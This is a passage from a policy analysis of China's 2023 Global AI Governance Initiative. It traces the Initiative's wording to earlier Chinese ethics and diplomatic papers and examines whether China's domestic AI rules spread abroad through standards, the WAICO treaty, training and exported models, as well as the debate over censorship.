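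China could hardly have asked other governments to adopt these parts of its system while telling them that no country should interfere in another's social order. Lang Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes national AI policy as a matter of each country's sovereignty. Her interview is reproduced in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* ("Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance"), which Backer (2024) published with a commentary. The absence of these parts from the Initiative is weak evidence that it was not based on the domestic rules, because a drafter who started from those rules would also have had to cut them.

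The Initiative omits the social protections in the domestic rules, which cover delivery workers' pay and rest, children's screen addiction and help for elderly users. This omission is harder to explain, because these clauses would have offended nobody abroad and the one on workers was unusual enough to advertise.

The three rules, in turn, contain nothing on military AI, open source, exclusive groups of countries, the needs of developing countries or a UN institution. The nearest provision is Article 6 of the generative AI measures, which encourages Chinese participation in writing international rules on generative AI. It shows an interest in diplomacy three months before Xi's speech but doesn't indicate what China would propose. The measures and the Initiative both mention monopolies, but in different senses. Article 4(3) of the measures forbids companies to use their algorithms or data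 for monopolies, whereas the "technological monopolies" in the Initiative are those that keep technology from other countries.

### Where the wording came from

Much of the Initiative's language on governance is older than any of the three rules. In June 2019 an expert committee linked to the science ministry published eight principles, the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They include the goal of increasing human wellbeing and the phrase about AI that people can review, monitor, trace and trust, with the same four terms in the same order. Their sentence on theft, tampering and leaking differs from the Initiative's by one word. "Agile governance", meaning rules that officials adjust as the technology changes, is the heading of the eighth principle.

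The same committee issued a set of ethical norms in September 2021. Article 3 of the Chinese text contains the Initiative's exact phrase about keeping AI always under human control. In the norms, the phrase follows the rights to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction and to shut a system down, which the Initiative omits. The norms were never binding in the way the CAC's rules are. CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), states in its introduction that the document specifies neither enforcement nor punishment.

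Chinese diplomats had already used some of this language. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) opens much as the Initiative does, with a call for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security and a similar list of invited participants. It asks "especially major countries" to be prudent with military AI, opposes drawing ideological lines, and objects to the use of "advantages in AI technology" against other countries' sovereignty. The phrase "advantages in AI technology" is the one missing from the Initiative's English version.

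A second paper, the Chinese central government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), followed in November 2022. Xinhua (2022) reported that Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented it in Geneva at a meeting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Initiative's ethics clause repeats the paper's opening with small changes and keeps the odd expression "power boundaries". The paper also opposes "exclusive groups" and, like the Initiative, puts agile governance and tiered management side by side, which makes it a closer source for the tiered-management phrase than either domestic rule.

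Only two of the seven shared phrases point specifically to the generative AI measures. One is "authenticity and accuracy". The 2021 norms and the 2022 paper both list accuracy among the qualities data should have, but neither mentions authenticity. The two words go together naturally, so a drafter could have arrived at the phrase independently.

The clause on discrimination is better evidence, because it combines two sources. Its list of stages, from data collection through algorithm design to application, matches the 2019 principles almost word for word. The principles name no grounds of discrimination, but the Initiative adds ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender. These appear in the same order in Article 4(2) of the measures, interrupted only by "region". The simplest explanation is that someone took the sentence from the principles and added grounds from the measures.

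Two other pieces of evidence that the Initiative grew out of the domestic rules, its release by the CAC and its timing, are weak. Digital Policy Alert dates the CAC's release to 18 October, two days before the Foreign Ministry's English page, but the CAC may only have handled publication. The timing is even weaker evidence, because the Initiative came after the ethics documents and position papers as well as the rules.

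Shared instructions from the leadership would explain some of the overlap. In a Cyberspace Administration of China question-and-answer sheet on the generative AI measures, an official says the measures respond to problems including bias, discrimination, false information and data risks, all of which appear in the Initiative. The official presents the measures as carrying out instructions from Xi, who had told the Politburo to value the development of general AI and guard against its risks. Officials writing the Initiative would have followed the same instructions, whichever agency they worked for.

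Scholars have reached different conclusions, mostly without comparing the clauses. Backer thinks that China, the European Union and the United States all try to project their own AI frameworks abroad, and that each framework reflects the political and economic model it came from. This claim is about great powers in general and would hold even if the Initiative and the rules had no sentence in common. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) similarly argues that China's behaviour abroad follows from its domestic goals and a "prudent but accommodative" policy logic. That description closely resembles the "tolerant and cautious" supervision in Article 3 of the generative AI measures, a phrase the Initiative does not use. LeidenAsiaCentre's evidence concerns goals such as technological development and avoiding isolation, which can shape diplomacy independently of the CAC's rules.

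ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* comes closest to denying that the Initiative grew out of the domestic rules. It describes foreign policy and domestic regulation as "two somewhat independent problems". In its account, Beijing went its own way on domestic regulation but adopted widely accepted language about ethics in its foreign policy, largely by learning from the West. The dates are consistent with this account. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, less than a month before the Chinese committee published its own. UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021. Both documents cover fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. But these themes are too common to show who borrowed from whom, and the Initiative's close matches in phrasing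 are all with Chinese documents.

The two lines of policy were probably less separate than ChinaTalk suggests. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) found that a fairly stable group of officials, academics and company staff, led by the government, produced China's AI ethics policy. The CAC also consulted widely among experts, so people who worked on both sets of documents could easily have carried phrases from one to the other.

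Based on its wording alone, the Initiative looks like a compilation of earlier ethics and diplomatic papers, with a few additions from the newest domestic rule. Saying that it grew out of the three rules would overstate the connection, because none of its distinctive phrases can be traced only to the recommendation or deep synthesis provisions, and it omits the rules' most characteristic duties.

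The CAC has since used wording from the Initiative in domestic policy as well. Its 2025 statement on labelling says the new measures help to build "open, fair and effective governance mechanisms", a phrase that is identical in Chinese to one in the Initiative's preamble. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, the amended Cybersecurity Law also requires AI ethics standards and risk monitoring, so AI ethics, the subject of the expert committee's 2021 norms, now has a legal basis.

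## How the approach is carried abroad

Gao Lin, the CAC official who presented the Initiative to foreign journalists, proposed that standards writers treat it as a guiding framework. Gao made the proposal in early November 2023, during a week of meetings held by TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. Gao also wanted the Initiative raised in China's international exchanges, put on the agenda of major events and promoted on as many platforms as possible, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

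China has promoted its approach abroad. When a UN commission collected national contributions on science policy in the age of AI in November 2025, China (2025) submitted the text of its 2023 Initiative. Evidence that other countries have adopted the approach is much harder to find.

### Standards

TC260 took up Gao's first proposal within China. In September 2024 it published an AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and remedies whose stated purposes include implementing the Initiative. A foreign regulator could borrow the sampling method and pass marks from the numerical tests that Chinese chatbots have to pass, but would have to replace the political items on the list of risks. No foreign regulator is known to have done this.

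At a forum beside the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, speakers described what China could offer other countries. *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (Fu, 2026), an article for the state-run China Economic Net, sorts their suggestions into four groups: certification of companies, marking of AI-generated content, safety testing in particular industries, and ways to limit AI's use of power and water. Only content marking comes from the CAC's rules. The four groups do not include the algorithm registry or the large-model filing, which are the core of the domestic system.

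Certification is also an odd example, because it involves a Chinese company adopting an international standard. Huawei obtained a certificate in March 2026 under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, after a Swiss firm audited five of its business groups and nearly 100 sites. Huawei does want more such standards. Its vice president for standardisation, Gan Bin, told the forum that they would give the company rules to follow when it builds products. Chinese engineers can influence those standards by helping to draft them, but they have to persuade engineers from other countries, so the result is unlikely to look much like a CAC rule.

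Standards may also have become less central to Beijing's plans. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a shift from infrastructure and technical standards towards remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance.

### Action plans and a new organisation

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Most of the plan's thirteen points are about development: infrastructure, data, energy, industrial uses and help for poorer countries. In the point on safety, China asks countries to explore tiered and category-based management, build a system for testing risks and look into ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. Tracing services is close to what the CAC does with labels and logs. The plan is not binding, and it doesn't specify which agency should do the tracing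 or whether companies have to file anything.

WAICO is based on a treaty, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed that day. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said in remarks carried by the business news site Yicai (2026).

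In an article-by-article account of the agreement, the legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) writes that Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes, which amount to spreading AI, widening cooperation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, and dealing with risks. Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions, one of which is to "align and coordinate AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". The RCC is a communications body of post-Soviet states, six of which signed the agreement. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) puts "harmonizing technical standards" first among the main functions.

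This function is the part of the treaty that could most plausibly carry China's domestic rules abroad. Members could, for instance, agree on a common test for chatbots, and China already has one. Yet Magliveras mentions no duty to register algorithms or assess models before release. Article 10 opens membership to every state and sets no requirements, so a country with no AI rules can join.

Under the voting rules, a majority could conceivably push such a test through. Every member has a seat on the Council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, so if all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would be a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. Magliveras thinks that WAICO could in time issue legally binding principles without a further treaty. That is speculation, since WAICO has yet to adopt its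 rules of procedure, and a member that disliked the result could leave on a year's notice.

Chinese officials have been telling prospective members the opposite, that joining will not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on a country's AI development, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The report lists three areas of work: training and other capacity building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. It does not list aligning governance rules, which is in the treaty, as a separate area.

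The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted for it on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, and was the first to do so. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to the Russian state news site Vesti.ru (2026). Magliveras points out that an organisation of three members would have a quorum of two, and that a single vote could then pass a decision. This could happen if the other member present abstained. In its November remarks, the Foreign Ministry was still talking about getting WAICO into operation, so it is too early to look for effects on any country's laws.

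The July 2026 conference produced two more plans, one on cooperation and development and the other on ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The ethics plan calls for "categorized and tiered risk prevention and control" and for agile governance, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). Both phrases appear in the Initiative, but they were already side by side in China's 2022 position paper on AI ethics, so their reuse shows continuity in Chinese diplomacy more than the influence of the CAC's rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guided the plan with other parties, which Xinhua does not name. Countries are to act "in light of their national conditions", which leaves each government to define the tiers and their consequences.

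A phrase from the Initiative has also appeared in talks with the United States. After Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said the two countries had agreed to keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The three domestic rules have no real counterpart to the phrase about human control, so Washington could have accepted it without accepting anything from the CAC.

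### Training and technology

China promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries if divided evenly. Fu also lists planned centres for AI applications with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The list also includes the use of Mazu, a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, in 30 countries.

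Courses could matter more than one would expect from the number, because a small country may have only a handful of officials working on AI. An official who spends a month in Shanghai learning how the filing system works might go home and propose a similar one. This depends on who attends and what they study, since a course on building weather models would have little effect on regulation. Fu suggests Mongolia as an early case of Chinese experience spreading abroad, but its former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, described plans for young Mongolians to take graduate degrees in AI and for the country to develop the technology with Chinese partners. Those plans would give Mongolia engineers but don't show much about what law they would work under.

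### Products

China's rules could also spread through exported software, without any foreign government agreeing to them. Sheehan argued in July 2023 that the regulations would become "the default settings for Chinese technology exports", affecting, for example, the content controls on language models in Indonesia. The reasoning is that a company that has trained its model to satisfy the CAC may not bother to train another for customers abroad.

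The law does not require this. The CAC's final generative AI measures, published three days after Sheehan's paper, exempt services that are not open to the public in mainland China. Heron, the imaginary start-up in Hangzhou, could offer Indonesians a chatbot without filing it or blocking keywords. ByteDance has long run two video apps, Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere. Keeping two versions of an app is routine, since the restrictions mostly affect moderation and ranking.

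Filters do not count towards China's pass mark for a language model's answers, so a company has to train limits on what the model may say into the model itself. If the company then publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone who downloads them also gets those limits. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and the Initiative encourages open source.

There is some evidence that this happens. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. The DeepSeek models repeated about four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models tested. The centre had an interest in the result because the US government competes with China in AI, but its method suited the question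 because filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the answers.

The tests could not separate the effect of the rules from that of the training data. A model trained on the Chinese internet learns from text that censors have filtered for decades, and would probably pick up official positions even if the CAC tested nothing. Sheehan's argument depends on the rules themselves having an effect, though the cause makes little difference to a user in Jakarta.

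Companies can also change a model's defaults. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. A well-funded company can do this, but a school or small business probably won't, so the content limits still affect some users abroad, mostly those who use the model unchanged. The filing, official testing and registry requirements apply only in China.

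### Has any country copied the system?

In a talk that Fu reports, Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management, described two ways China's experience might spread. Governments drafting their own rules can study China's and borrow the parts they like, or countries can work together to write frameworks for problems that none of them can handle alone. One result of the July conference is an example of the second approach, a UN framework for industrial AI that Chinese and British institutions helped develop.

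Borrowing is the more likely route for something like the algorithm registry. John Higgins, who chairs the International AI Governance Association, told Fu that governments unable to design their own rules "can take ready-made solutions from others that suit them". Influence is also hardest to prove by this route, because governments seldom list what they have copied. A public register of algorithms is weak evidence of copying by itself, because it can serve other purposes. Britain's informs the public about government algorithms, and the Netherlands launched one in 2022 for much the same reason. Stronger evidence would be a rule requiring private companies to file with a regulator or pass an assessment before release, especially if the requirement depended on a service's influence over public opinion.

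Vietnam comes closest to China's approach. Its AI law, passed by the National Assembly in December 2025 and in effect since March 2026, divides systems into high, medium and low risk. Before putting a high- or medium-risk system into use, providers must notify the science ministry of its classification. High-risk systems must also go through a conformity assessment first. Because Vietnam is a neighbouring one-party state, these requirements look at first like a copy of the Chinese system.

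The details of Vietnam's law suggest EU influence at least as much as Chinese influence. "Conformity assessment" is the EU's term, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also combines assessment with registration for high-risk systems. Vietnam's tiers depend mainly on the harm a system could do to people's lives, health and rights and to public interests or national security, whereas the CAC's filing duty depends on a service's capacity to influence public opinion or mobilise the public. Vietnam's drafters may well have read the Chinese rules, but there is no documented Chinese source for the notification and assessment duties. The WAICO agreement cannot explain them either, because Vietnam signed it almost five months after its law took effect.

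Kazakhstan, a founding member of WAICO, has had its own AI law since January 2026. The law grades systems by risk and requires labels on synthetic content. China and the EU also do both, and neither measure amounts to filing before release. *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Kemelova, 2026) presents the law as part of a national programme that also includes a supercomputer, a presidential council on AI and a planned data-centre complex of up to one gigawatt. Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister who signed for Kazakhstan, said that countries now compete for talent, computing power, data and "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules". Kazakhstan has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and wants its regional office for Central Asia. It seems to want investment and a say in future rules, and nothing in Kemelova's account suggests that it took its existing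 rules from China.

### The dispute over information control

One criticism of China's AI diplomacy concerns competition. In *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that the spread of Beijing's regulatory standards would lower barriers for Chinese companies exporting models and raise costs for American ones. The forecast is plausible, because a company that already passes a test at home has an advantage wherever another government adopts the same test. So far, however, there is little sign of governments adopting the tests.

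The more serious complaint is that the Initiative helps governments control what people can read and say. *The Digital Silk Road* (2024), a report by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, makes a broader case, arguing that Chinese internet infrastructure and Chinese ideas about governing the internet have spread together in Cambodia, Malaysia, Nepal and Thailand. Applied to the Initiative, the argument rests on its treatment of sovereignty, under which foreign AI providers should obey local law and each government decides for itself what counts as manipulation or disinformation. A government that wanted chatbots to stay silent about a stolen election could cite the Initiative against any company that refused.

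Beijing replies that it is imposing nothing and that developing countries asked for this. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, calls WAICO a response to "the call of the Global South" to narrow the digital divide. The assurance about unnecessary constraints and the ethics plan's deference to national conditions are part of the same reply. The reply has some merit, since thirty-eight countries signed up within four months, the members include democracies such as Brazil and South Africa, and many of these governments have had little influence on AI rules written in Washington, Brussels or the OECD.

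But the reply answers only the charge that China is telling other governments to censor. The critics' better argument is that the Initiative lets governments that already want to censor justify it as respect for national differences. On the evidence so far, China provides other governments with a justification for censorship more than a method. They still have to write their own rules and find the staff to enforce them, which took China several years.

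Other governments can also invoke the sovereignty principle against Chinese companies. If a widely used Chinese model gives Indonesians Beijing's version of events in the South China Sea, where the two countries' claims overlap, Indonesia's government could object that this is the kind of manipulation of opinion the Initiative opposes.
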